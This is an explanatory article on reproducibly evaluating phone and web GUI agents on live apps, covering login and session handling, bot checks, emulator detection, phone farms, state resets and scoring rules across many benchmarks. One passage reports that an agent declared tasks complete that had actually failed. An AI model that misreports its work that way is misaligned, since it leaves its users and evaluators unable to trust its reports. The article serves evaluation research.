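# Reproducible evaluation of AI agents on live public apps that need logins and cannot restore state

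## What does a reproducible test of an agent need, and what does a live app withhold?

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, tapping, typing and scrolling as a person would. Developers build these agents to do tasks on phones and websites, such as adding a calendar appointment, answering a message or booking a hotel. Researchers test an agent by giving it a list of tasks and counting how many it completes. A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks together with the software that runs and scores them.

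Many of the tasks people would like to delegate to agents take place in live apps, the public apps and websites that companies run for real users, such as shops, travel sites, messengers and food delivery services. Testers don't control these apps. An app may look different from one day to the next, testers cannot restore its data after a task, and they often have only the screen to judge whether the task succeeded.

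### One run, from instruction to verdict

Suppose an agent is told to order a margherita pizza to the home address for no more than $20, including delivery. A run is one attempt by one agent at this task.

The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the phone. Many agents also receive the accessibility tree, which lists the elements on the screen with their labels and positions. Android provides this tree for screen readers and similar aids. A model takes these inputs and a record of earlier steps, and returns one action from a small set: tap a point, type text, scroll, go back, open an app, or wait. Software carries out the action, the app responds, and the agent receives a new screenshot.

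The agent opens the delivery app, closes a discount pop-up, searches for "margherita", picks a restaurant and puts a pizza in the basket. At the checkout, a service fee brings the total to $21.40, so the agent goes back and tries a cheaper place. Eventually it presses the order button and issues a special action that declares the task complete. A run also stops if the agent declares the task impossible or uses up its step budget, the number of actions the tester allows. A success check, which may be a program, a person or a model, then determines whether the agent completed the task.

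The agent's own claim that it has finished is a poor substitute for that check. *Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) found that 14.5% of the tasks one agent declared complete had failed. Comparing the agent's taps with a recorded correct sequence doesn't work well either, because a step usually has several valid actions. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo et al., 2025) counted an average of 2.95 per step across 508 phone tasks. The test has to judge the outcome, which for the pizza task means one order for the right pizza, sent to the right address, with a total of $20 or less.

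*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, (S, O, A, T, R). S is the set of possible states of the environment, O is what the agent can observe, and A is the set of actions it can take. The function T: S × A → S gives the next state for each state and action, and R: S × A → {0, 1} equals 1 when the task is done. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees a screen and not the whole state behind it. For a reproducible test, the tester has to set the starting state, keep T from changing between runs, and read enough of the state behind the screen to work out R.

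### What makes a test repeatable

A repeatable test needs a known initial state, an environment that responds the same way each time, and a reliable success check. It also needs enough runs to account for variation in the agent's own behavior.

The initial state is everything that can affect a run when it begins: the device, the app version, the account, and the data on the app owner's servers. For example, an agent faces a different task if the basket still holds a pizza from an earlier run than if it is empty. Resetting means returning all of this to what it was before the run.

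A known starting state can still vary between runs, as long as the tester chooses and records each variation and can restore it. Variation matters because a script can score well from a single fixed starting state just by replaying recorded actions. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's successful action sequences and had a small script repeat them without reading the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with one fixed starting state each, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, the visual theme and the opening screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

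The environment must also stay the same during and between runs. If the same tap in the same state opens a list of restaurants on Monday and an advertisement on Tuesday, two agents tested on those days have faced different tasks. D'Oro and colleagues name the usual causes of this drift in live services: interface updates, changes in data, network interruptions, and A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of its app to different users.

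They recommend checking success by reading the app's internal state wherever possible, because a confirmation screen can look fine even when the pizza is on its way to an old address.

The number of runs a test needs depends on how much the agent's results vary, and they often vary a lot. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense task and 0.10 in another. Averages over many tasks vary less, but they still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a benchmark score from a single run per task shifts by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is used, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

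For a single task, the uncertainty is much larger. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the margin of error of a success rate. When an agent succeeds in all of n runs, the 95% interval goes from n/(n + 3.84) to 1. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, and the lower end rises above 90% only after 35 successes in a row.

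Researchers summarise repeated runs with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. D'Oro and colleagues object to pass@k for GUI agents because each run changes the state of the app. For example, an agent that orders the right pizza on its third try may already have bought two wrong ones.

### How AndroidWorld does it

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) became the standard benchmark for phone agents. It has 116 tasks across 20 Android apps, which run on an emulator, software that imitates a phone on a computer. The emulated phone is always a Pixel 6 running Android 13. Before every task, the benchmark sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so that "tomorrow" always means the same day. Most of the apps come from F-Droid, a repository of open-source software, each in one fixed version, and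 the rest are part of Android.

Each task has its own code for set-up, checking and tear-down. For a task that involves sending a text message, the set-up code draws a random phone number and a random message, writes them into the instruction, and empties the phone's message database. The agent then tries to send the message using the phone's screen. When it stops, the checking code searches the database for a message with that number and text. The tear-down code empties the database again so that no messages carry over to the next task.

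The program reaches the database through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a developer tool that here gives it full access to files, settings and app data. The check still works if a button moves or changes colour, because it reads the messages the app has stored. For a few tasks where this is impractical, such as setting a timer without starting it, the check reads the elements on the screen instead.

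The random details come from a seed, a number that produces the same choices each time it is used. A tester can therefore vary the tasks and still give two agents the same ones. The same agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different seeds, so testing with only one of them would not have shown how much the score depends on these details.

### The pizza order on a live app

All of this depends on the apps Rawles and colleagues picked, which need no login and can keep their data on the device. The phone then holds all the relevant state, so whoever controls the phone controls the test. A delivery app mostly displays data stored on a company's servers, so a tester can't remove an order by clearing the app's storage on the phone, or reopen a closed kitchen by turning back the phone's clock.

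| | Text message in AndroidWorld | Pizza order in a live delivery app |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The task needs none | Past orders, saved addresses and membership can change what the app shows, and the company keeps the history |
| Offers and prices | No counterpart; the seed fixes the number and the text | The company and the restaurants set fees and discounts, which may differ by user and by hour |
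| Stock | No counterpart | Dishes sell out and restaurants close, whatever the tester does |
| Record of the result | A database on the phone, open to the tester | A database on the company's servers, closed to the tester |

The price limit shows how these gaps add up. Say the first agent uses a new account, gets a welcome discount and pays $16. The second agent uses the same account an hour later. The first run has used up the discount and the cheapest pizza now costs $22, so the second agent should report that the task is impossible. If it does, the tester can't easily tell a correct refusal from an incomplete search, because nobody outside the company has the full list of what was for sale at that moment.

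*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents milder cases of the same problem. The same search brought up different suggestions on different devices, which could lead an agent to take a different path, and the items available in a shopping cart differed between environments. Im and colleagues also cite pop-ups, cached user data and app updates, and observe that, as a result, most benchmarks with running apps use a small set of open-source or tightly controlled ones.

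Under the formal definition, the tester of a live app cannot set all of S or keep T fixed, and has to estimate R from roughly the same screens the agent sees.

### Why not stay with controlled apps?

One reason is that agents now score so high on AndroidWorld that there is very little room to tell a good agent from a better one. Its best agent in 2024 completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that five agents were at 100% on the public leaderboard on 9 November 2026, each based on a single trial. The paper's own agent averaged 98.0% on three fresh seeds, solving 94.0% of the tasks in all three runs and every task in at least one.

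A ceiling alone, though, is a reason for harder tests, not live ones. Kong and colleagues built a harder controlled benchmark, and the best system when it was released completed 51.7% of tasks. The best of 19 agents reached 50.27% on the apps that Feng and colleagues rebuilt.

The stronger reason is coverage. AndroidWorld's apps include a calendar, a note-taker, a recipe manager and the system settings. Kong and colleagues point out that it has no shopping or workplace messaging, and it has nothing like a delivery service either. Rawles and colleagues defend their selection by arguing that open-source apps are often harder to use than popular ones, whose makers have polished the interface and added shortcuts. Their interfaces may well be harder to use, but an offline recipe manager doesn't have fees that appear at the checkout or offers that expire.

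Laboratory scores do not seem to carry over to live apps. The agent in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld but only 42.0% of its developers' own tasks, which used Chinese mobile services on physical phones. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so the 40-point gap can't all be attributed to leaving the laboratory.

### Three things "reproducible" can mean

Researchers use the word for three different achievements, and a test can manage one without the others.

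*Exact repetition* means that the same actions lead through the same screens to the same end, which is necessary for examining a particular failure. *Score reproducibility* means that a second set of runs gives the same success rate, within a stated margin, even if individual runs go differently. *Ranking reproducibility* means that the agents come out in the same order. If a redesign of the delivery app lowers every agent's score by ten points, the scores change but the ranking stays the same. Two agents that are one point apart may swap places even if each reproduces its score to within two points.

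None of these is automatic, even on AndroidWorld. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) took 80 runs in which an agent had made a mistake and replayed the recorded actions to try to return to the moment of the mistake. In 15 cases, the replay reached a different state. A main cause was leftover state from earlier tasks. Some Android screens list recently used apps first, so the same tap can land on a different item.

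Six models each ran the same tasks four times, with the same software, app versions and seeds. A model's best and worst total scores differed by 0 to 5.2 percentage points. Screenshots sometimes caught the phone mid-animation, and the models' calculations varied slightly with how the server grouped requests.

Changes in the test rules move scores much further. FinalRun's developers reported that their agent scored 97.4% on AndroidWorld. Lim and colleagues measured 71.6% when they ran it with a Google Gemini model, and Ying and colleagues measured 59.9% with a newer Gemini model. Ying and colleagues, who were comparing rival agents with their own, held every agent to the official step budget and gave no credit for work done through adb instead of the screen. The official budget is about ten steps for a simple task, while the rivals' released settings allow up to roughly 120. The three figures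 don't contradict one another, because they come from different set-ups, though all are reported as FinalRun's score on AndroidWorld.

Changing the test environment can also reverse the ranking of two models. Lim and colleagues compared two models on a benchmark of 116 tasks where the testers controlled the phone, the apps, the clock and the data. On the ordinary emulator, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking solved 84 tasks and its smaller relative GUI-Owl-1.5-2B solved 77. Inside Docker containers, which package software so that it runs alike on different machines, the larger model solved 63 and the smaller one 78. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger model's drop of 21 tasks, because identical runs differed by at most six.

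## Why are logins and virtual devices obstacles?

AndroidWorld requires only a computer that can run an emulator. Testing an agent on a live delivery app also requires an account the company accepts and a device the app will run on. Both take work to set up, and either can fail halfway through an order.

### What a login adds to a test

A test account is one that researchers create and own for evaluation. Creating one usually means registering an email address or phone number and entering a code from a text message, and some services also check identity documents. A benchmark can need many of these accounts. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 80 Chinese apps using three phones. Each phone has all 80 apps installed and logged in to verified accounts, so the team has to maintain up to 240 logins.

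Logins also expire. When someone logs in, the company's server gives the app a session token, a string of characters that the app stores and sends with later requests in place of the password. The server can stop accepting the token after a fixed period, after a password change, or when something about the login looks unusual. The app then shows its login page, and an agent halfway through the pizza order can't continue unless it has the password and can read the text message with the new code.

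Login problems are common enough that Xiaomi, which makes phones and develops a GUI agent for them, designed its test system to handle them. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) says that a phone may lose its login at any time or trigger an app's "risk control", the automatic checks for suspicious activity. Some phones then need a cooldown period before they can take another task. When a login expires, a staff member opens the phone's screen in a web browser and logs in again by hand.

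Tests that run at the same time can also interfere with each other. If eight agents use one delivery account, they share one basket, and a pizza that one agent adds can push another agent's total above $20. Some services also limit how many devices can use an account. Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2024) ran into such limits with *SPA-BENCH*, a benchmark of 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps, and had to move some tasks to other devices. Giving each phone its own account avoids both problems, but the accounts then have different histories.

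Those histories matter because apps use them to choose what to show. Chen and colleagues asked people to record a reference solution for each task and told them to avoid shortcuts that depend on recommendations or on the user's past activity. Such a shortcut might not appear for another account. *MAS-Bench* (2025), whose 11 apps include Amazon, YouTube and Gmail, uses dedicated accounts to keep recommendations "relatively stable". The recommendations can't be completely stable, since every run adds searches and clicks to the account's history.

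The company can also suspend an account. The tests can continue on a replacement account, but it doesn't have the old account's orders, follows and recommendations, so they start from a different state.

Many services restrict automated use in their terms, and those terms still apply when a researcher owns the account. Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) present *AndroidDaily*, a benchmark of 350 tasks across 94 commercial apps, and encourage anyone who applies their method to new apps to comply with the terms of service. A benchmark of that size could require checking 94 sets of terms, any of which may change during the study.

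### Leaving logins out, or logging in beforehand

The simplest response is to choose tasks that don't need an account. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of how well phone agents remember information, favours apps whose main functions work without a login, because testers can then reset the device quickly. Its apps include Amazon and the travel planner Citymapper. An agent can search a shop and compare prices without logging in, so this approach covers a fair amount of everyday use. But it leaves out most tasks that involve past orders, private messages or saved addresses, which people would also want an assistant to handle.

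Other benchmarks, including MAS-Bench and those by Chen and colleagues and Sui and colleagues, log in before the test begins. Every agent then starts from the same state, and a delayed verification text can't make a run fail. But the test no longer covers what an agent does when a login expires, which a user's agent will eventually face. Xiaomi's engineers treat login pages, identity checks and payment authentication as situations an agent has to recognise, and include them in its training data.

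Even if researchers log in before a test starts, the test is hard for others to repeat. Researchers can publish their tasks and code, but publishing the password would let anyone change the account, and a second laboratory would still need the phone that receives the login codes. The second laboratory normally has to create its own accounts, which have different histories from the originals.

Wu and colleagues work around this by letting outside researchers connect to their three phones over the internet, watch the screens, and have an agent send actions. Everyone can then use the same accounts, but each visitor's runs can change the history that the next visitor's agent finds.

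Privacy also limits sharing, because recordings of a logged-in phone can show names, addresses and messages. Sui and colleagues use only accounts they own and remove personal details from the screenshots in their paper. They release the tasks, scoring guidelines and evaluation code, but not the raw recordings. Withholding the recordings protects people who appear in them, but it also means other teams can't rejudge the original runs.

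### When a bot check ends the run

Many apps and websites try to distinguish people from automated programs. The best-known method is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer systems often show no puzzle and instead assess the browser, session, account and user behaviour.

A check meant to block automated programs works as intended when it stops a GUI agent. But the run then ends early, so the tester can't tell whether the agent could have completed a task such as ordering a pizza.

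The tester can't recreate the check afterwards. Its result can depend on the account, the device, recent activity and the company's current rules, and the company stores much of this information on its own servers. A recording of the run shows the page that appeared after the check, but not all the information used to decide the result. If the tester repeats the same taps the next day, the company treats them as a new session and decides again. Even an exact copy of the phone wouldn't reproduce the first result, because the company still has its record of the earlier session.

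The tester therefore has to decide how to count such runs. Chen and colleagues class CAPTCHAs, network failures and Android malfunctions as unexpected errors. When one occurs, their software automatically repeats the task to avoid penalising the agent for something outside its control.

How the tester scores runs blocked by bot checks can considerably affect a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Bot checks block agent A in 5 of them, and it completes 57 of the other 95. They block agent B in 20, and it completes 48 of the other 80. If the tester leaves out the blocked runs, both agents score 60%. If blocked runs count as failures, agent A scores 57% and agent B scores 48%.

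Neither score is right for every purpose. If the checks appear at random, leaving out blocked runs gives a fair estimate of how well the agents operate the app. But agent B may have triggered more checks because it opened pages very quickly or kept repeating a search. In that case, leaving out the blocked runs hides a problem that users would also experience. Tasks with many steps may also trigger more checks, so the tasks in the remaining runs could be easier than those in the original list.

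Reporting successes, failures and blocked runs separately lets readers calculate either score, but evaluators must record why each run ended. Xiaomi's system saves the exception type, app state and account state with every run. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from vivo, another phone maker, also separates the model's failures from failures of the environment.

Testers can make one part of the problem repeatable by adding interruptions themselves. In one part of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, each step has a 20% chance of being disturbed by a repeated tap, an ignored tap, a loading page or a pop-up. The loading pages and pop-ups are prepared images, with five pages per app, and the pop-ups include login pages, CAPTCHAs and advertisements. A pop-up covers the agent's view of the real app, which continues underneath, until the agent taps the right place to close the pop-up.

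UI-TARS-1.5, the strongest of the 12 agents tested, completed only 42% of tasks with pop-ups, compared with about 60% with each of the other disturbances. Another agent, M3A, completed 4% with pop-ups and between 17% and 23% with the others. These results show how agents react once an unexpected page has appeared, but not how often a live service would interrupt an agent or whether it would let the agent continue.

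### What a snapshot saves

An emulated phone exists entirely as data on a computer, so the emulator can save its state, including memory and storage, to disk as a snapshot. Loading the snapshot restores the installed apps, their files and settings, and usually the screen that was open at the time.

The files include the session tokens, so a tester can log in once by hand, save a snapshot, and start later tests with the apps already logged in. Chen and colleagues did this and also saved other preparations, such as a contact for the messaging tasks. MAS-Bench has a similar ready-made virtual phone, with permissions granted and test accounts logged in.

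Emulators also let one computer run several tests at once. Chen and colleagues report that a computer with 24 processor cores and 64 GB of memory could run up to eight emulators, depending on how much computing power the agents needed.

But a snapshot saves only the phone's side of the login. If the server no longer accepts the saved login token, the restored app will require a password. Copying one snapshot to eight emulators also makes the same account appear on eight devices, which some services don't allow. And a snapshot doesn't undo changes on the company's servers, so Chen and colleagues had to reverse some by hand, such as by unsubscribing from channels.

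Tasks can also interfere with each other if the tester doesn't load the snapshot before each one. Chen and colleagues restored it at the start of each experimental cycle and reset the emulator after an agent had finished all its tasks, so an earlier task could leave changes behind for a later one. To reduce this risk, they varied the details of related tasks, for example by asking the agent to create folders with different names.

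### Can SPA-Bench test apps that need a login?

Wu and colleagues say that SPA-Bench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, can't support apps and tasks that need an account or use a lot of memory. This is one of the reasons Wu and colleagues use physical phones.

The part about accounts is wrong as a description of SPA-Bench. Its tasks include publishing a post on Facebook, sending an email from Gmail and following an account on X, all of which require a login. Chen and colleagues also say their snapshots preserve login credentials.

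Chen and colleagues could not run all their tasks on emulators, because of limits on logging in from several devices and because some apps did not work with the emulator's version of Android. They ran certain WhatsApp and OneNote tasks and most of the Chinese tasks on physical phones, where they could not use snapshots. Half of the 340 tasks are Chinese, so this affected more than 85 tasks, or over a quarter of the benchmark.

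MemGUI-Bench and SPA-Bench also disagree about which apps work on emulators. MemGUI-Bench excludes X, Facebook and Instagram as incompatible with Android emulators. SPA-Bench has tasks in all three, and the only English apps it lists as needing physical phones are WhatsApp and OneNote.

Both accounts could be accurate. SPA-Bench appeared in 2024 and MemGUI-Bench in 2026, and the companies may have changed their apps or their checks in between. The two teams may also have used different versions of Android. A statement that an app "works on an emulator" is therefore useful to another tester only if it includes the app version, the Android version and a date.

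### Why apps refuse emulators

Some apps may fail on an emulator because they need more memory than it has, or contain code for a type of processor that it doesn't imitate well. Others detect the emulator and refuse to run, or run with restrictions.

Companies have reasons to do this, since virtual phones make it easier to create fake accounts or commit fraud on a large scale. An app can use a device-integrity check, such as Google's Play Integrity for Android, to assess whether it is the genuine, unmodified app and whether it is running on a genuine device. The app company's server receives the result and then allows the request, asks for more proof or refuses it.

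The server can reject a virtual device at any stage. A delivery app might open normally on an emulator, show restaurants and fill a basket, and then refuse the payment. Testers who only check that the app starts could discover this after they have written all their tasks, so they need to complete each task on the device they plan to use.

The teams that use physical phones give similar reasons. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, mainstream commercial apps commonly detect emulators, and many can't run reliably on virtual devices. Wu and colleagues found that emulators often failed to run real apps stably or support logins, and could crash frequently. Engineers at vivo add that virtual devices can't reproduce many conditions that cause failures in real use, including CAPTCHAs, account states, unstable networks and the many versions of large apps.

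It is hard to tell from this evidence how common the problem is. Wu and colleagues give no failure rate. They also work at Xiaomi, so all three reports come from phone makers, which can obtain hundreds of phones more easily than a university laboratory can. The phone makers' experience is mostly with Chinese apps, and Chen and colleagues also had much more trouble with Chinese apps than with English ones. MAS-Bench, by contrast, runs Amazon, YouTube and Gmail on a virtual phone. A study that tried the same tasks in a hundred apps on physical and virtual phones, and counted the failures, would give testers a better basis for choosing between them.

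Xiaomi has a large collection of physical phones, but it also uses hundreds of virtual devices. Its engineers send an app to a virtual device if it runs stably there, and to a physical phone if it depends on real hardware, a real network or a real account. They use the virtual devices for experiments in which the opening page, the stored data and the account must be exactly the same each time.

### Running a phone farm

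A phone farm is a collection of physical phones that software controls remotely. Xiaomi's has hundreds of phones and dozens of tablets from nearly ten brands, and the phones cover the 100 commercial apps with the most traffic. vivo also trains its agent on hundreds of phones. Wu and colleagues' three phones are a small version of this setup.

Before a phone joins Xiaomi's farm, staff install the apps, log in to the accounts, use them for a while to "warm up", and deal with permission requests that could interrupt a task. The phone then regularly reports its condition, including whether it is online, which accounts are available and how strictly the apps' risk controls are treating it. When idle, the phone requests a task, and the scheduler assigns one only if the phone's condition fits. Xiaomi chose this arrangement because a phone can become unusable while a task is queued.

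This keeps the phones busy, but it can make a comparison between agents less fair. Apps can look different depending on the phone's brand, screen size and Android version. If one agent gets a large new phone for the pizza order and another gets a small old one, they see different screens. AndroidWorld avoids this by always emulating the same phone, a Pixel 6. On a farm, the tester can require a particular phone for each task, which means some waiting, or spread every agent's runs evenly across the phone models.

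### How long does a test take?

Sui and colleagues tested 12 agents on 350 tasks using physical phones and capped each run at 40 minutes. One agent could therefore need up to 350 × 40 = 14,000 minutes, or about 233 hours, on a single phone. The table shows how the maximum changes with the number of phones, assuming the phones work around the clock and share the tasks evenly.

| | One phone | Three phones | Eight phones |
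|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one run per task | 233 hours (10 days) | 78 hours (3 days) | 29 hours (1 day) |
| 12 agents, one run per task | 2,800 hours (117 days) | 933 hours (39 days) | 350 hours (15 days) |
| 12 agents, three runs per task | 8,400 hours (350 days) | 2,800 hours (117 days) | 1,050 hours (44 days) |

Most tests should take less time than this, because agents often finish or give up early. Sui and colleagues also limit each run to 60 steps. Gemini 3 Flash, their best agent, took an average of 14.7 seconds to choose an action, so choosing 60 actions would take about 15 minutes. At that rate, the whole list would take up to 86 hours on one phone or 11 hours on eight, plus the time the apps need to respond. These figures all exclude the time needed to prepare accounts, reset apps and repeat runs that a CAPTCHA interrupted.

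Sui and colleagues say they tried each task only once per agent because of the 40-minute runs. This makes small differences in scores hard to interpret. For example, Seed1.8 scored 46.3% and Seed2.0 Pro scored 45.4%, a difference of three tasks out of 350, and a second round of runs could easily reverse their order.

The time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of the model's servers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30 seconds per step and often ran out of time on long tasks. It scored 58.6%, compared with 62.0% for the faster Gemini 3 Flash. Some of that gap may reflect waiting time, and the same model could score differently when its servers are less busy. Testers can help readers see this effect by reporting how many runs reached the time limit.

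Adding phones can shorten the test, but installing all 94 apps on eight phones would require up to 752 logins. Sui and colleagues also had a person monitor every run, so extra phones save time only if one person can watch several screens or more people are available.

The tester could reduce the number of logins by keeping each app on a single phone. The video editor CapCut has the most tasks of any app in AndroidDaily, with 31. Even at 40 minutes each, these would take less than 21 hours, within the 29 hours that eight phones need for the whole list. Tasks that use several apps would complicate the plan, because all their apps have to be on the same phone.

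### Does any account give the same result?

Wu and colleagues publish the installation files for their 80 apps so that other researchers can run the benchmark on their own phones. They add that logging in with any account "does not affect evaluation outcomes". If that were true, the difficulty of sharing accounts would largely disappear.

It is plausible for many of their tasks. They check success with rules about what the agent taps and what appears on the screen. One task is to change the profile picture on the video app Bilibili to a random one, and the agent passes if it taps "Avatar" and then "Shuffle". Those buttons should be available whatever the account's history.

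Other tasks on their list clearly depend on the account. One asks the agent to find updates from people the user follows on Bilibili and like their posts, but a new account follows nobody and so has no such posts to like. Another asks it to play the news about every stock on the user's watchlist in a finance app, and a new account's watchlist may be empty. A third asks it to check orders that are awaiting payment. An agent with a new account could open the right page and find no orders, and whether it passes would depend on the exact rule for success.

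Feng and colleagues give examples in which search suggestions and the items available in a shopping cart differed. These are weaker evidence against the claim because they compare the same app at different times or on different devices, so the account may not have caused the differences. The examples show that two testers can't assume they will see the same screen, and that a task about the contents of a cart may differ between them, but not that an agent's score changed.

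The claim therefore fails for some of the 1,080 tasks and remains untested for the rest. To test it, researchers could run one agent on the same phone several times with each of several accounts, switching between accounts so that changes in the app over time affect all of them equally. If scores differ no more between accounts than between repeated runs on one account, the choice of account has little effect on scores on those tasks.

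Testers can also prepare accounts to match in the ways that affect the task. Sui and colleagues do something similar when they log in and load any content a task needs before a session. For the Bilibili task, a benchmark could require the account to follow three named channels, each with at least one recent post. Another laboratory could then set up its own account in a few minutes, without anyone else's password.

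## What can be put back after a task, and what cannot?

When an agent uses an account that researchers have prepared for a test, it changes the account, for example by following a channel or adding a pizza to the basket. How hard a change is to undo depends mostly on where the app stores it and who else can see it.

### Four kinds of effect

*UINavBench* (Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks by the changes they can leave behind. The Apple benchmark has 116 tasks in 36 apps, and each run takes place on a physical iPhone that software controls remotely.

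| Effect | Example | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Searching, or moving around an app | None |
| Local | Setting an alarm | Resetting the phone removes the alarm |
| External, private | Creating a note in a cloud account | A script deletes the note |
| External, public | Following a podcast channel | A script unfollows the channel |

External changes are stored on a company's servers, so a script opens the app after the run and undoes them through its interface, using the phone operating system's automation functions. Some tasks also need set-up before each run. For example, an agent can delete a note about concerts only if the note exists, so a set-up script has to create it first.

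Whether a task belongs in the "none" category depends on which changes the tester chooses to ignore. Agrawal and colleagues don't count changes to advertisements or recommendations, although a search can affect both. Wu and colleagues are stricter in MobileBench-OL, where they clear the search history after a task such as looking up the price of gold in the news app Toutiao. This removes the old search from the screen, but the company may still use it to choose recommendations.

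Agrawal and colleagues left out tasks that need a payment, a camera or motion sensor, or a physical device such as a smart vacuum cleaner. They also left out tasks that raised concerns under an earlier taxonomy of the effects of phone actions. The taxonomy is apparently the one in *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), since four of that paper's five authors also worked on UINavBench.

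That taxonomy began with three levels of reversibility and ended with five, partly because workshops with 12 experts showed how much timing matters. Some apps let users retract a message only within two minutes. Cancelling an order is simple before it ships, but afterwards the user has to return the goods. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as an email confirming the cancellation or an entry in a shared document's edit history. The right level can be hard to judge, and two people who independently labelled recorded phone actions chose the same one only 55.5% of the time.

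Actions that are harmless on their own can also add up. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a benchmark that plays a song on a streaming service at scale can artificially increase the song's popularity. If 12 agents each play a song three times, the tester cannot remove the 36 plays afterward. They make no difference to a hit, but they could be most of the plays an amateur recording ever gets.

### Why restoring the phone isn't enough

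When an agent subscribes to a YouTube channel, YouTube's servers store the subscription under the test account, and the phone keeps at most a copy. Loading a snapshot removes only that copy. When the app next opens, it fetches the account's subscriptions from the servers, so the next agent given this task finds the account already subscribed.

This is why Chen and colleagues had people unsubscribe by hand after each experimental cycle. The work grows with the number of tasks and cycles, and a person can miss a subscription, especially if an agent chose the wrong channel and nobody knows to look for it.

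Undoing a task's changes is easier for researchers with access to the server. Like AndroidWorld, *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, gives each task its own set-up and tear-down code, which can create database entries and later remove them. Testers of a live app have to undo changes through the same interface as ordinary users.

### Having an agent undo the tasks

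After each round of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues have a GUI agent, UI-TARS-1.5, carry out inverse tasks that undo the effects of earlier tasks.

For example, one task in the shopping app Pinduoduo is to turn on senior mode, which enlarges the text and changes the layout. In the inverse task, the agent opens the app and taps "Personal Center" at the bottom right. If a "Close Large Text" button appears at the top right, the agent taps it and then taps "Close Senior Mode". If the button doesn't appear, senior mode is already off, so the agent does nothing.

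The "if" matters because the tested agent may not have turned senior mode on. Many settings use one switch for both on and off, so tapping it without checking its state could turn on a setting that was off.

Wu and colleagues sort tasks into four categories by the reset they need. A task-level reset undoes one particular task, such as one involving senior mode. An app-level reset works for several tasks in the same app. For example, clearing Toutiao's search history resets both a search for the price of gold and a search for a company's share price, and emptying a shopping cart resets several shopping tasks.

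The third category covers tasks that need no reset because they only involve viewing content or navigating an app. One of Wu and colleagues' examples, opening the first article in Toutiao's picture channel and liking it, doesn't fit this description well. Under Agrawal and colleagues' scheme, a like would be an external change, and probably a public one. Nobody removes the like, though it may not affect the next round because a different article will probably be first by then.

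Resetting the remaining tasks is infeasible. For example, after an agent marks all messages as read on the video app Bilibili, there is no reliable way to tell which ones were unread.

Wu and colleagues widen the success condition for infeasible tasks. The task of marking all messages as read counts as a success if the agent taps the button that does this, or if it reaches the message page and finds nothing unread. For a sign-in that users can do only once a day, the agent passes if it taps "Sign In" or if the text "Signed in today" appears on the screen.

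This is fair to the day's second agent, which can't sign in again, but that agent has an easier task. It only has to find the right page, while the first agent also had to tap the right button.

### How often do the resets work?

Wu and colleagues had UI-TARS-1.5 carry out 255 resets and asked people to check the results. The failure counts in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

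| Part of the benchmark | Resets | Success, checked by people | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (12 popular apps) | 65 | 96.92% | 2 |
| Long-Tail (68 less common apps) | 102 | 94.35% | about 6 |
| GUI-Reasoning (functions that are hard to find) | 23 | 95.65% | 1 |
| Noise-Robust (Base tasks with added interruptions) | 65 | 92.31% | 5 |
| Total | 255 | about 94.6% | about 14 |

At this rate, about 14 of the 255 resets fail in each round. The number of tasks affected in the next round could be lower, because a failed reset does no harm if the tested agent never made the change, and even UI-TARS-1.5 completed only about half of the benchmark's tasks. It could also be higher, because goods left in a shopping cart after one failed reset can affect several tasks in that app.

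Fourteen tasks are 1.3% of the benchmark, too few to change the ranking of two agents whose scores are far apart. They matter more in the smaller parts of the benchmark. Mobile-Agent-V2 completed 25 of the 60 GUI-Reasoning tasks and UI-TARS-1.5 completed 23, so state left over from earlier tasks could change which agent scores higher if it affected two or three tasks.

Wu and colleagues list no resets for the Long-Horizon part, whose 60 tasks take at least 20 steps each. But one of these tasks is to follow the writers of four books in a reading app, and another is to add three songs to a list of favourites. These changes stay on the account unless the resets for other parts happen to cover them.

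### What leftovers do to the next run

Changes left by one agent can make a task easier or harder for the next. In an example from Wu and colleagues, once one agent has set a company address, later agents can skip that step. Senior mode, if left on, can make a task harder because it changes the screens an agent has to read.

Sometimes the task is already done before the agent starts. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks is to follow the singer Jay Chou on NetEase Cloud Music. If the account already follows him, a careful agent will do nothing, but a rule that requires a tap on "Follow" would count this as a failure. A less careful agent might tap the button and unfollow him.

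A check that looks only at the final state can also wrongly pass an agent that did nothing. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes a related fault in VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on websites that researchers host themselves. Some tasks asked the agent to subscribe to forums of a certain kind when no such forums existed. The check confirmed only that there were no new subscriptions, so an agent could pass by taking random actions or none at all.

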